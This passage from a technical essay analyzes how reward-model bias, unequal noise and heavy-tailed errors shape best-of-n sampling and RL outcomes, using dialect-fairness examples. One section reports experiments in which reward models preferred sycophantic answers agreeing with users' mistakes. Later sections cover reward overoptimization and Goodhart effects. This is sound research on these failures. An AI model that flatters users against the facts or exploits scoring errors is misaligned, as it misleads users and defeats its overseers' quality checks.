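|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| 90% | 87% | 83% |
| 50% | 41% | 34% |
| 10% | 7.1% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

If a chatbot writes in African American Language 1% of the time and optimization lowers that to 0.5%, the rate falls by only half a percentage point, but such answers become half as common. A low starting rate is the more realistic case for most minority dialects, and an audit that reports only percentage points would make the change look negligible. If the base policy never produces an attribute, neither method can make it appear, however much the reward model favors it.

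A change in a group's share of winning responses does not prove that there is a scoring error. Selection depends on the whole gap between the groups' scores, which is the sum of any true difference in quality and the scoring error. For example, if mainstream answers are better by 0.2 standard deviations because the base policy writes them more fluently, a perfectly accurate reward model would raise their share to 59% at n = 16.

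An unchanged share doesn't prove that the reward model is accurate either. Suppose the disfavored answers are better by 0.2, but the reward model has a mean shift of 0.2 against them. The two groups' scores then have identical distributions, and the share stays at 50% for every n, although an accurate reward model would have raised the better group to 59%. To separate bias from a real difference in quality, an auditor needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward model, such as matched answers with the same content or ratings from people who speak the dialect.

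### The shape of the upper tail

As n grows, selection depends on a smaller set of top-scoring responses, so the shape of the distribution's upper tail matters more. In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) study this in a model of hiring. A committee ranks applicants from two groups whose true potential follows the same distribution, but it divides the potential of everyone in one group by a bias factor b.

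They concentrate on power laws, in which the chance of exceeding a value t is t^(−k), because lifetime citations, sales and downloads roughly follow such distributions. If there are α disfavored applicants for every favored one, the chance that a disfavored applicant takes the top place approaches

α × b^(−k) / (1 + α × b^(−k))

The expression does not depend on the number of applicants. With equal groups, k = 2 and a committee that divides the disfavored group's potential by 1.1, that group takes 45% of the top places whether there are a hundred applicants or a million. If potential has an upper limit, though, the best applicants in both groups cluster near the maximum, and even a small bias drives the disfavored group's chance of a top place toward zero as the pool grows.

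Their bias multiplies scores, but taking the logarithm of every score turns it into a constant mean shift. This keeps the scores in the same order, so best-of-n picks the same winner. The power law becomes an exponential distribution, and the log odds of the favored group settle at exactly d above their base value (derived). The next table compares three distribution shapes for a base share of 50% and d = 0.2.

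| Distribution of scores | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with a fixed maximum | 56% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| Normal | 55% | 59% | 66% |
| Exponential | 55% | 55% | 55% |

If a constant shift is added to scores that follow a power law, the bias even fades. At k = 3, the favored share is between 51% and 52% at n = 1,024, because the gaps between the top scores have become much larger than the shift. The same d, measured on ordinary responses, is thus compatible with almost no amplification and with the near-total loss of one group. (Heavy tails in the scoring error, as opposed to in quality, cause separate problems that later experiments address.)

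The direction can reverse as well if the two groups' tails differ. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. Suppose that every mainstream answer scores 1, and that answers in African American Language score 0 except for one in a hundred, which scores 3. The average gap is 0.97 in favor of mainstream English. From a base share of 50%, reinforcement learning raises the mainstream share to 70% at β = 1, but the share is back at 50% at β of about 0.44 and below 1% at β = 0.2. Best-of-n does the same, with a mainstream share of 96% at n = 8 and 0.6% at n = 1,024. (The numbers here are derived from their general example.)

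Shapira and colleagues plot the scores of responses that agree with the user and responses that correct the user for three randomly chosen prompts. The distributions are skewed to varying degrees, so treating them as two normal curves a fixed distance apart is a simplification even before any optimization. Unequal noise can also make one group's tail longer, even when both groups have the same average score.

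Kleinberg and Raghavan mainly study the Rooney Rule, a hiring policy that reserves at least one interview for a candidate from an underrepresented group. They ask when the rule improves the average quality of the finalists. For two finalists, equal groups and k = 2, it does so only if the committee undervalues one group by a factor of about 1.85 or more (computed here from their formula). With a smaller bias, the rule overcorrects and quality falls slightly. For bounded distributions and equal groups, they prove that the rule always helps in a large enough pool, provided that the bias keeps even the best disfavored candidates below the maximum. Whether correcting a small bias improves quality therefore depends on the setting, but the loss of representation can be substantial either way.

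### An experiment with sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the score gap predicts the effect of best-of-n sampling. In some prompts, the user asks a factual question and adds a wrong guess, such as "Can muscle turn into fat if you don't exercise?" followed by "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

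Each prompt had 128 responses, 64 generated with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to be accurate and correct any mistake. Public reward models trained on human preferences, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the responses that agreed with the user's mistake had the higher average score. This proportion was similar across reward models, so using a larger model did not prevent the problem. The proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

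They next divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-n on responses from a separate language model. The share of sycophantic answers rose with n on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and fell on the others. The gap measured on one model's responses therefore predicted the direction of change in another's. A developer would need this to hold to use such a test before optimization.

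The result confirms only the direction of the change, not how closely its size follows the formula for normal scores. The same reward model also supplied the gap and chose the winners, so some consistency between them was expected. It was less certain that the gap would carry over to responses written without instructions to agree or to correct. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment, and they point out that those instructions may also have changed the style of the responses. If a reward model gives higher scores to an encouraging tone, part of the measured gap reflects tone rather than agreement.

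They also compared the language model with a version trained by PPO, which was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism, because both were existing public models and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scores that defined the gap.

The reward models favored correction on most prompts, and an average over all prompts could have hidden the opposite tendency on a third of them. Opposite group biases in stories about surgeons and nurses can also cancel in the average, even while best-of-n makes both kinds of story more stereotyped. The formulas apply to one prompt at a time, and the overall change in share is the average of the changes on individual prompts. An audit should report how many prompts have a gap in each direction as well as the overall average.

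### One selection and many

In a well-known 1996 simulation from organizational psychology, Martell, Lane and Emrich found that a slight bias in performance ratings left few women at the top of a company after many rounds of promotion. *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) extended the simulation to companies of several sizes, with a bias of 1% or 5%. The largest company had seven levels, with about 20,000 managers at the bottom and one chief executive at the top. If the percentages are shares of the variance in ratings, as is usual in this literature, a 1% bias between groups of equal size is a d of 0.2 (derived).

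In the simulation, the proportion of women fell from one level to the next, and it fell less in small companies, where a manager faces fewer competitions on the way up. When the company promoted many managers at once, the new level looked much like the one below it, because little selection had taken place.

*Little Things Matter a Lot* (Kang, 2024) gives the example of two law firm associates who must pass 96 monthly reviews to become partners. One has a 99% chance of passing each review and the other has a 98% chance. This slight disadvantage compounds over the 96 reviews, so their chances of making partner are 38.1% and 14.4%.

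Best-of-n gives each response its biased score only once, so the bias does not compound as it does in a promotion ladder. Raising n from 16 to 1,024 adds competitors to a single selection, which is closer to Kleinberg and Raghavan's committee ranking all the applicants together. In the normal case, the favored share rises from 59% to 66%, a modest change for 64 times as many samples.

A developer can repeat best-of-n by training the model on the winning answers and sampling again from the new model. If each new model's answers vary as much in score as the old one's did, each round of best-of-16 at d = 0.2 adds about 0.36 to the log odds of the favored share. Three rounds raise that share from 50% to about 74%, compared with 67% for a single selection from 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 samples (both derived). The bias compounds only if the same reward model, or another with the same error, scores every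 round.

The promotion simulations depend on similar conditions. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated the 1996 simulation and found that men's cumulative advantage took decades of typical promotion cycles to appear. The advantage also required a constant difference in average ratings, equal variance within each group, and people leaving at random at a low, constant rate. When they relaxed these assumptions, a difference in variance between men and women often had a larger cumulative effect than a difference in averages.

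## The optimizer's curse when scores are noisier for one group

A reward model can be right on average about two groups' answers and still favor one group if its scores for that group are less precise. Picking the highest of many scores tends to pick one with a large positive error, and such errors are more common in the group with noisier scores. Selection makes the winner look better than it is even when the scores are equally precise for both groups, but unequal precision also affects which group wins.

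### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose three answers to a question all have a true quality of zero. A reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is unbiased, but the highest of the three overstates its answer's true quality by an average of 0.85 standard deviations.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*, a paper on decision analysis, in which a company might estimate the value of several investments and choose the highest. The expected disappointment is the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. With equally good options, it grows with their number, from 1.03 standard deviations with four to 1.54 with ten. With 30 it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The same calculation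 gives 1.77 for best-of-16 and 3.25 for best-of-1,024.

The answers don't have to be equally good. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winner scores at least as high as the answer that is truly best, and its true quality is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large as the best answer's. The random errors don't affect which answer is truly best, so that answer's overestimate averages zero, and the winner's averages zero or more.

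Real differences in quality reduce the disappointment. If three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1 and the noise still has a standard deviation of 1, the disappointment is 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. The original paper reported a disappointment of 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

Shared errors also reduce the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good options whose estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the chosen option then looks too good. If both errors always go the same way, the chance is 50% and the average disappointment is zero. An offset that shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally is a shared error of this kind.

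The optimizer's curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions, except that one chooser estimates the values of many objects, whereas in an auction many bidders estimate the value of one. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner’s Curse* traces the winner's curse to three petroleum engineers, who argued in 1971 that oil companies had earned low returns on offshore leases because they ignored what winning implied about their estimates. Each company's estimate might be right on average, but a company tended to win only when its estimate was the highest. Thaler (1988) points out that rational bidders avoid the winner's curse by allowing for it in their bids. Some recent papers use "winner's curse" for both.

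The curse also differs from a constant bias. If a reward model scores every answer one point too high, even a randomly picked answer is overrated by one point, and subtracting a point fixes the problem. The optimizer's curse appears only when answers are selected for their high scores, and it grows with n.

Because of the optimizer's curse, the highest-scoring answer tends to be worth less than its score. In the normal model, that answer is still the best choice if every score is equally noisy, but the ranking becomes unreliable when some scores are noisier than others.

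### How the noisier group wins more often

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an almost exact label that reads 50. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but the commenter added random errors of up to 19 to their labels. Five of those labels were above 50, and the highest was 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of about 50.

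*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models this effect in hiring and college admissions. True quality follows the same normal distribution in both groups. The decision-maker's estimates of it are unbiased but noisier for one group, perhaps because the decision-maker has less experience with its members. The noisier group's estimates include more very high and very low values, so the group is overrepresented when fewer than half the candidates are selected and underrepresented when more than half are.

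The reward model in the earlier example is typically off by half a point for answers in mainstream English and by a full point for answers in African American Language, so the noise variances are 0.25 and 1. If true quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups, the score variances are 1.25 and 2. The reliabilities, meaning the shares of score variance that come from true quality, are then 0.8 and 0.5. If the base policy writes half its answers in each dialect, best-of-n gives these results (derived).

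| n | Wins by answers in African American Language | Average quality of winning mainstream answers | Average quality of winning answers in African American Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 53% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 64% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1,024 | 92% | 3.3 | 2.2 |

Answers from the group with noisier scores win more often, but the winning answers are worse on average. In this model, an answer's expected quality is its score multiplied by the score's reliability. A mainstream answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.4, while an answer in African American Language with the same score has an expected quality of 1.5. People who compared the chatbot's final answers would find those in African American Language clearly worse, even though the base policy writes both dialects equally well. They might blame the language model for a difference caused by the noisier scores.

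At n = 2 the shares don't change, because both groups' scores are symmetric around zero and each group wins half of the comparisons between them. An audit that reports only win rates or average scores would therefore miss the problem with this reward model. An auditor has to compare the spread of the two groups' scores and check whether the extra spread is noise, since true quality can also vary more in one group.

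Unequal noise also lowers the winners' average quality much more than a mean shift does. Dividing each score by its group's standard deviation would give both groups half of the wins and raise the winners' average quality from 1.36 to 1.41 at n = 16, and from 2.26 to 2.60 at n = 1,024. Selecting on raw scores therefore loses 4% of the achievable gain at n = 16 and 13% at n = 1,024, compared with about 0.5% for a mean shift of 0.2 (all figures derived).

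Emelianov and colleagues prove the general version of this result for large pools in which the decision-maker keeps a fixed fraction of candidates. Selecting both groups at equal rates always yields higher average quality among those selected than ignoring group membership. When fewer than half are selected, the best rule picks the noisier group less often than the other. This rule shrinks noisy estimates toward the average, as Smith and Winkler do to correct the curse, and ranks candidates by the resulting expected quality. The proof assumes that estimates are unbiased and that the groups are equal in quality. Emelianov and colleagues do not claim that equal rates help when the estimates are also biased.

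The noisier group can be a minority or the majority, depending on what causes the noise. Emelianov and colleagues expect estimates to be noisier for minorities when the cause is a shortage of past data, which is the more likely cause in reward models. They also discuss test scores that vary more in one group because of the test-takers themselves, in which case the noisier group could be the majority.

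### Why unequal noise overtakes a mean shift

Under KL-regularized reinforcement learning, a pure mean shift keeps the gap between the groups' average scores constant, so the log odds rise steadily with 1/β. When only the noise differs, the groups start with the same average score, but optimization raises each group's average by its score variance divided by β, so the noisier group's average rises faster.

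The same result comes directly from the formula for a normal distribution. If a group's scores have mean μ and variance v, the average of exp(s/β) over the group is exp(μ/β + v/(2β²)). Dividing one group's average by the other's and taking logarithms gives (as a derivation)

rise in log odds = δ/β + (v₁ − v₂)/(2β²)

Here δ is the mean shift in favor of the first group, and v₁ and v₂ are the two groups' score variances. Doubling 1/β doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

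As before, the KL divergence is roughly σ²/(2β²), where σ² is now the average score variance. The effect of a mean shift on the log odds therefore grows with the square root of the KL divergence, while the effect of unequal noise grows in proportion to the KL divergence. The table compares a mean shift of d = 0.2 with the noise levels from the dialect example, assuming equal base shares.

| KL divergence | Favored share with the mean shift | Favored share with unequal noise |
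|---|---|---|
| 1.8 nats | 59% | 68% |
| 5.9 nats | 67% | 90% |
| 10 nats | 71% | 97% |
| 50 nats | 88% | over 99.99% |

Best-of-n follows the same pattern. In the dialect example, the log odds that a winner with score s is in African American Language are about 0.15 × s² − 0.24. Both s² and the KL divergence grow roughly with log n. If the groups instead differed in mean but had equal variances, the log odds would depend on s rather than s².

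*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) summarizes a similar result that the organization theorist James March found in 1991. March modeled firms competing for the top performance in an industry, where the firms' performance differed in average and variance. As the number of competitors approaches infinity, the top performer is likely to be the firm with the highest variance, whatever its average.

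A reward model can have both errors at once, and they can point in opposite directions. Suppose the scores for African American Language are noisier but also shifted down by d. Those answers lose share under light pressure and gain it back under heavier pressure. The two effects cancel at a KL divergence of

KL = 2 × (d/v)²

where v is now the difference between the two score variances divided by their average (derived). In the dialect example v is 0.46, so a shift of 0.2 dominates only up to about 0.4 nats. A shift of 0.6 dominates up to 3.4 nats, and before that the share of answers in African American Language falls as low as 40%.

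In that example, the noise has twice the standard deviation for one dialect, which is probably extreme. The accuracy audit by Mire and colleagues implied a difference closer to 20%, but that figure is for users' prompts and responses translated together, not for competing responses. If it also holds for competing responses, the crossing point for d = 0.2 depends heavily on how noisy the scores are overall. It is about 2 nats if the reliability for mainstream English is 0.5, and about 11 nats if the reliability is 0.8. Reinforcement learning typically reaches around 10 nats before true quality falls, so either error could dominate in practice, and few audits of reward models report enough to tell which.

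All of this assumes normal noise, under which a higher score always means higher expected quality. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows that this can fail. In its simulation, half of the new firms have high skill, performance is skill plus luck, and the worst-performing 10% of firms are replaced each period. With normally distributed luck, the share of highly skilled firms keeps rising. If luck has a long tail, meaning extreme values are fairly common, the share rises at first and then falls back toward 50%, because the longest survivors were mainly very lucky.

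The reversal occurred only when luck persisted. When each firm drew new luck in every period, selection kept working even if luck had a long tail. A reward model's error on a given response normally persists because scoring the same text again gives the same number. So if one group's scores had long-tailed errors, extreme selection could fill the output with that group's answers, even though they would be no better than the group's average answer.

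### When the groups are users

When the noise in reward scores depends on who is asking, it affects how much each user gains from selection rather than which group's answers win. The audits described earlier suggest that reward models are less accurate for some users.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the true gain from picking the best-scoring of several candidates. With normal quality and noise, it equals the reliability times the standard deviation of the scores times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The standard deviation of the scores is that of true quality divided by the square root of the reliability, so

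quality gain = standard deviation of quality × √reliability × expected maximum

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and a quality variance of 1, the gains over the base policy are as follows (derived).

| n | Users with reliability 0.8 | Users with reliability 0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 1.58 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| 1,024 | 2.91 | 2.30 | 0.61 |

Both groups gain at every n, and users with noisier scores always get 79% of what the others gain. But the absolute difference keeps growing as n increases. Users with noisier scores would need about 48 samples to match what the others get from 16, and nearly 30,000 to match what the others get from 1,024.

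Whether this is amplification depends on the measure. The ratio of the gains stays the same after n = 2, but the difference in answer quality grows from zero to 0.33 at n = 16 and nearly doubles by n = 1,024. That growing difference counts as amplification by the definition given earlier. It is also the better measure of what users experience, because they receive the answers themselves. Still, this is a milder harm than a falling share of output, since optimization improves the answers for both groups.

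At n = 16, the winning score is 1.97 points above the base average for users with reliable scores and 2.50 points above it for users with noisier scores, even though quality improves less for the second group. A developer who looked only at scores would wrongly conclude that the second group benefits more.

Hu and Tang tested their formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. A model proposed four rewrites at a time, a small set of test questions supplied the noisy scores, and a large held-out set measured the true gains. With 16 test questions, the top-scoring rewrite's true advantage over the average candidate was only 1% to 51% of its measured advantage. The normal model predicted that ratio with an average error of 0.06 across nine settings, though it overestimated the ratio where the true effects had heavy tails. The scores came from test questions rather than a reward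 model, but the experiment supports using reliability to predict how much of an apparent gain is real.

In the ideal reinforcement learning solution, average quality rises by the covariance between quality and score, divided by β. Independent noise doesn't affect that covariance, so both groups of users gain equally at the same β, although KL divergence is higher on the noisier prompts (derived). The gap in the table appears only with best-of-n or in comparisons at equal KL divergence.

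That equality assumes that uncertainty adds variation to the scores, but uncertainty can also push them closer together. When a reward model can't predict which answers labelers prefer in some dialect, training can lead it to score those answers nearly alike, because the loss penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose the model compresses its scores until a one-point difference predicts a one-point difference in quality for both groups. In the dialect example, the gains from reinforcement learning would then be 0.8/β and 0.5/β, so the second group would get 63% of the first group's gain. Best-of-n would give the same results as before, because compressing all the scores for a prompt doesn't change their order.

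### Scores that barely vary

Flat scores also slow training. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time reinforcement learning needs to raise average quality by a given amount. The bound grows with the inverse cube root of the score variance, averaged over the training prompts, so if the variance is eight times smaller, the bound doubles. When the scores for likely responses are close together, the gradient is small. Razin and colleagues show that the higher-order derivatives are small too, so training can't quickly leave the flat region.

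Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can raise true quality more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, because the imperfect scores varied more. How much the scores vary also depends on the language model being trained, so a reward model that works well for one may barely improve another.

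Their bound averages over all prompts, but the result they build on holds for each prompt separately. The lower the variance of a prompt's scores, the smaller its contribution to the gradient. They did not study groups of users, but if answers to questions in one dialect receive nearly equal scores, the gradient will come mostly from questions in other dialects. Users of the first dialect would then benefit only from improvements that carry over. Longer training would close only part of the gap, because the ideal solution also stays near the base policy when score differences are small compared with β.

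An auditor can check whether scores are noisier for one group by measuring the variance of the scores for each group's prompts, using responses from the model about to be trained. Variance alone is ambiguous, because high variance may be noise and low variance may mean that the answers are about equally good. Comparing the scores with human ratings of the same answers would distinguish these cases.

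### Accurate models with systematic errors

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that more data or a second, independently trained model is not enough to solve the optimizer's curse. Either might seem sufficient because Smith and Winkler's version of the curse comes from random noise. The paper studies organizations that fit a model to past data, use it to choose better decisions and then use a model to estimate the improvement. Of 55 *Management Science* papers that evaluated such decisions, 53 estimated the benefit this way.

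The estimates can be far too high even when the models are accurate on held-out data, stable across samples and well calibrated, and when one model chooses the decisions and another evaluates them using separate training data. One cause is misspecification, which means the model's form cannot represent the true relationship. A straight line may fit most of the data closely and still be badly wrong at the extremes, where optimization searches for improvements. The other cause is regularization, which keeps a model from fitting noise by pulling its estimates toward simple values, especially where data are scarce.

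Bastani and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a simulation of assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They designed the data so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% that published studies had reported for real programs. Repeating the estimates on resampled data did not reveal the error, because the false gains were stable.

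Reward models have the same vulnerabilities, and they have less data on minority dialects than on mainstream English. A reward model could therefore be accurate and calibrated on ordinary answers in African American Language but wrong about the unusual answers that optimization favors. A second reward model of the same design, trained on different comparisons from the same labelers, would probably make similar mistakes, so higher scores from both models would be weak evidence that answers in that dialect had improved. Ratings of the optimized answers by people who speak the dialect would be a better test.

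## What overoptimization experiments measured

In experiments, true quality eventually falls as optimization pressure increases, whereas the formulas derived so far for normally distributed scores imply that it always rises. To find where the decline begins, researchers have to measure the quality of optimized responses at many levels of pressure. Collecting that many human ratings is expensive, so they usually use scores from a second, larger reward model instead.

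### A reward model in place of people

In these experiments, a "gold" reward model stands in for human raters. It scores pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response counts as preferred. Researchers train a smaller reward model on these preferences, optimize a policy against the smaller model, and then score the policy's responses with the gold model. Because the experiments define true quality as the gold score, researchers can measure it without collecting human ratings.

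Gao and colleagues used a gold model of 6 billion parameters and smaller ones of 3 million to 3 billion, trained on 90,000 comparisons. True quality first rose with the score and later fell while the score kept rising. If D is the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in quality follows

best-of-n: gain = D × (a − c × D)

reinforcement learning: gain = D × (a − c × log D)

The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and c sets how soon it turns down. The values differ between the two methods. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Under this formula, quality peaks at D = a/(2c) and falls back to its starting level when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak (derived).

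At first, reinforcement learning improved quality less than best-of-n for the same increase in score, but its peak quality was higher. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Gao and colleagues also show that independent, normally distributed noise can't cause such a fall. The errors must either not be normal or depend on something else, such as how good the response is. So the group shares and quality gains derived earlier from normal scores are most trustworthy at moderate pressure, well before the peak.

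*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports overoptimization in a newer training method, reinforcement learning against a rubric (a checklist of criteria for grading answers). On medical questions unlike those used in training, true quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score being optimized rose to 72%.

The gold-model design can hide group bias. If the gold model gives lower scores to answers in African American Language, the experiment treats those scores as the answers' true quality. A smaller reward model that copied this bias exactly would appear to have no error.

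### How the amount of data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that more data then helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Their exact upper bound is

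gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence in nats, and M is the number of comparisons. The last quantity, p, is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt, and it measures how much comparisons for one prompt help with another.

The bound combines two limits. First, a policy with K nats can raise the average of a normal distribution by at most σ × √(2K), however good the reward model is. The second limit comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. In the model, the quality of each response is independent of the others, so nothing is known about responses outside the data, and the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy whose gain comes within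 a factor of about √2 of the bound when both limits are large.

The researchers tested the formula with Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter model, as the gold model and smaller reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts that people had given chatbots, they sampled 600 responses from one language model and paired them into 300 comparisons. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average quality reached with each reward model.

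For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in peak quality, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M, and 57.1% for M. These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but can't distinguish √(log M) from log M at this size. For the two larger models trained on error-free labels, paired tests favored √(log M).

Across all three sizes, the preferred formula explained 97% to 99% of the variance with error-free labels and 95% to 96% when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. The results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a direct approximation of the ideal reinforcement learning solution. They did not train a policy or use human preferences. The gold scores for the four prompts they examined were skewed, so the formula's assumption that quality is normally distributed is only approximate, although the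 formula still fits well.

### A group with a hundredth of the data

The study did not compare groups of users, but its formula can be extended to them. Suppose a reward model learns from a million comparisons written in mainstream English and ten thousand in African American Language. Once the data are the limit for both groups, the ratio of the two ceilings is

√(log 10,000 / log 1,000,000) = √(4/6) = 0.82

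so the best achievable gain is about 18% lower for the group with less data. The gap appears only under strong pressure, as these derived figures show.

| KL divergence | Ceiling with 1,000,000 comparisons | Ceiling with 10,000 comparisons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 nats | 3.4 σ | 3.4 σ | none |
| 10 nats | 4.5 σ | 4.3 σ | 4% |
| 13.8 nats or more | 5.3 σ | 4.3 σ | 18% |

A hundredfold difference in data thus has a modest effect, and none at all at the pressure of best-of-1,024. But the calculation depends on several assumptions:

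- The reward model learns nothing about one dialect from comparisons in the other. In reality, much of what makes a stain-removal answer good is the same in both, which would shrink the gap.
- Quality varies equally in both groups, and the constants inside the logarithm don't matter. If only 1% of compared responses are relevant to a given prompt, the full bound gives a difference of 27%, and the gap opens at 5.3 nats instead of 9.2.
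- The gain is proportional to √(log M). The experiments fitted a line with an intercept, and a negative intercept would make the relative gap larger.
- The reward model uses its data as well as possible. A real one can fall short of the ceiling and peak much earlier.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow with log(pM). If developers set one level of optimization pressure for everyone based on the total amount of data, it will be too high for the group with less data.

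### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. Very large errors are then rare, but not rare enough to ignore. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the base policy and still be no better than it.

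As a derived example, suppose the chance of a score above t is t^(−3), so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time and otherwise matches the base policy raises the average score by 15, with a KL divergence from the base policy of only 0.15 nats. If it instead produces a response scoring above a million once in every 100,000 responses, the average rises by the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the extreme scores are errors, true quality hardly changes, because nearly every response still comes from the base policy.

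By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, the ideal policy reaches arbitrarily high quality as the KL coefficient β approaches zero.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what happens to best-of-n when quality has an upper limit.

| Scoring error | Average quality as n grows |
|---|---|
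| Normal, independent of quality | Keeps rising toward the maximum |
| Laplace (an exponential tail), independent of quality | Levels off above the base average |
| Heavy-tailed, independent of quality | Returns to the base average, so any earlier gain disappears |
| Normal, but largest for the worst responses | Can fall below the base average |

The result in the last row does not require a heavy tail. If bad responses have the noisiest scores, they also get most of the very highest scores. In one such simulation, the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but quality still peaked and then declined.

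Current reward models show little evidence of heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues examined two of them using 30,000 random strings and 16,000 responses from a language model. Scores for the responses looked roughly normally distributed, though one model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for text with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. Producing the best text it found 1% of the time would have required 13 nats and raised the average score by about 0.02. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes widely used open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and heavy tails had to be added artificially for its experiments.

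Gui and colleagues looked for declines in real responses to math, science, coding and other tasks, and found them rarely and only in code generation. But each prompt had only 32 responses, so a decline beyond n = 32 would not have shown up. Light-tailed scores also don't prove that the errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent.

None of these studies compared the tails of different demographic groups. Suppose that all answers are equally good and half are in each dialect. The reward model's errors average zero and have the same standard deviation in both dialects. They are normally distributed for mainstream English but heavy-tailed for African American Language (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom). At n = 16, the highest-scoring answer is in African American Language only 39% of the time, because most errors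 for that dialect are smaller than those for mainstream English. At n = 1,024, the share rises to about 95% (derived). An audit of average scores and standard deviations would find no difference between the groups, and a test at n = 16 would show the opposite bias from the one at n = 1,024.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) models the shape of the tail as varying from prompt to prompt, so it could also vary between groups of users. If the reward model's errors were heavy-tailed only for questions in African American Language, strong selection would eventually bring answers to those questions back to the base policy's quality, while other users kept their gains.

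### Finding the peak

If quality rises and then falls, a developer can try to stop at the peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) provide an algorithm for this, HedgeTune, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. It takes a sample of responses with their scores and true quality, and replaces each score with its percentile. It then finds the n at which average quality stops rising.

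Gui and colleagues prove that average quality under best-of-n has no more turning points than the curve relating quality to score percentile. If quality rises with the percentile and then falls, average quality has only one peak. Khalaf and colleagues claim that there is at most one turning point whatever the relationship between score and quality, but a counterexample derived here shows that this is too broad. If a response at score percentile u (from 0 to 1) has a quality of u − u^10 + u^1000, average quality under best-of-n rises to 0.52 at n = 3, falls to 0.17 at about n = 90 and exceeds 0.9 at n = 10,000.

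Khalaf and colleagues also test a gentler method, soft best-of-n. It draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 all the responses are equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. In one experiment they altered the data so that higher scores meant lower quality among the top 5% of responses. With a well-chosen λ, soft best-of-n achieved about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n when n was about 50 or more.

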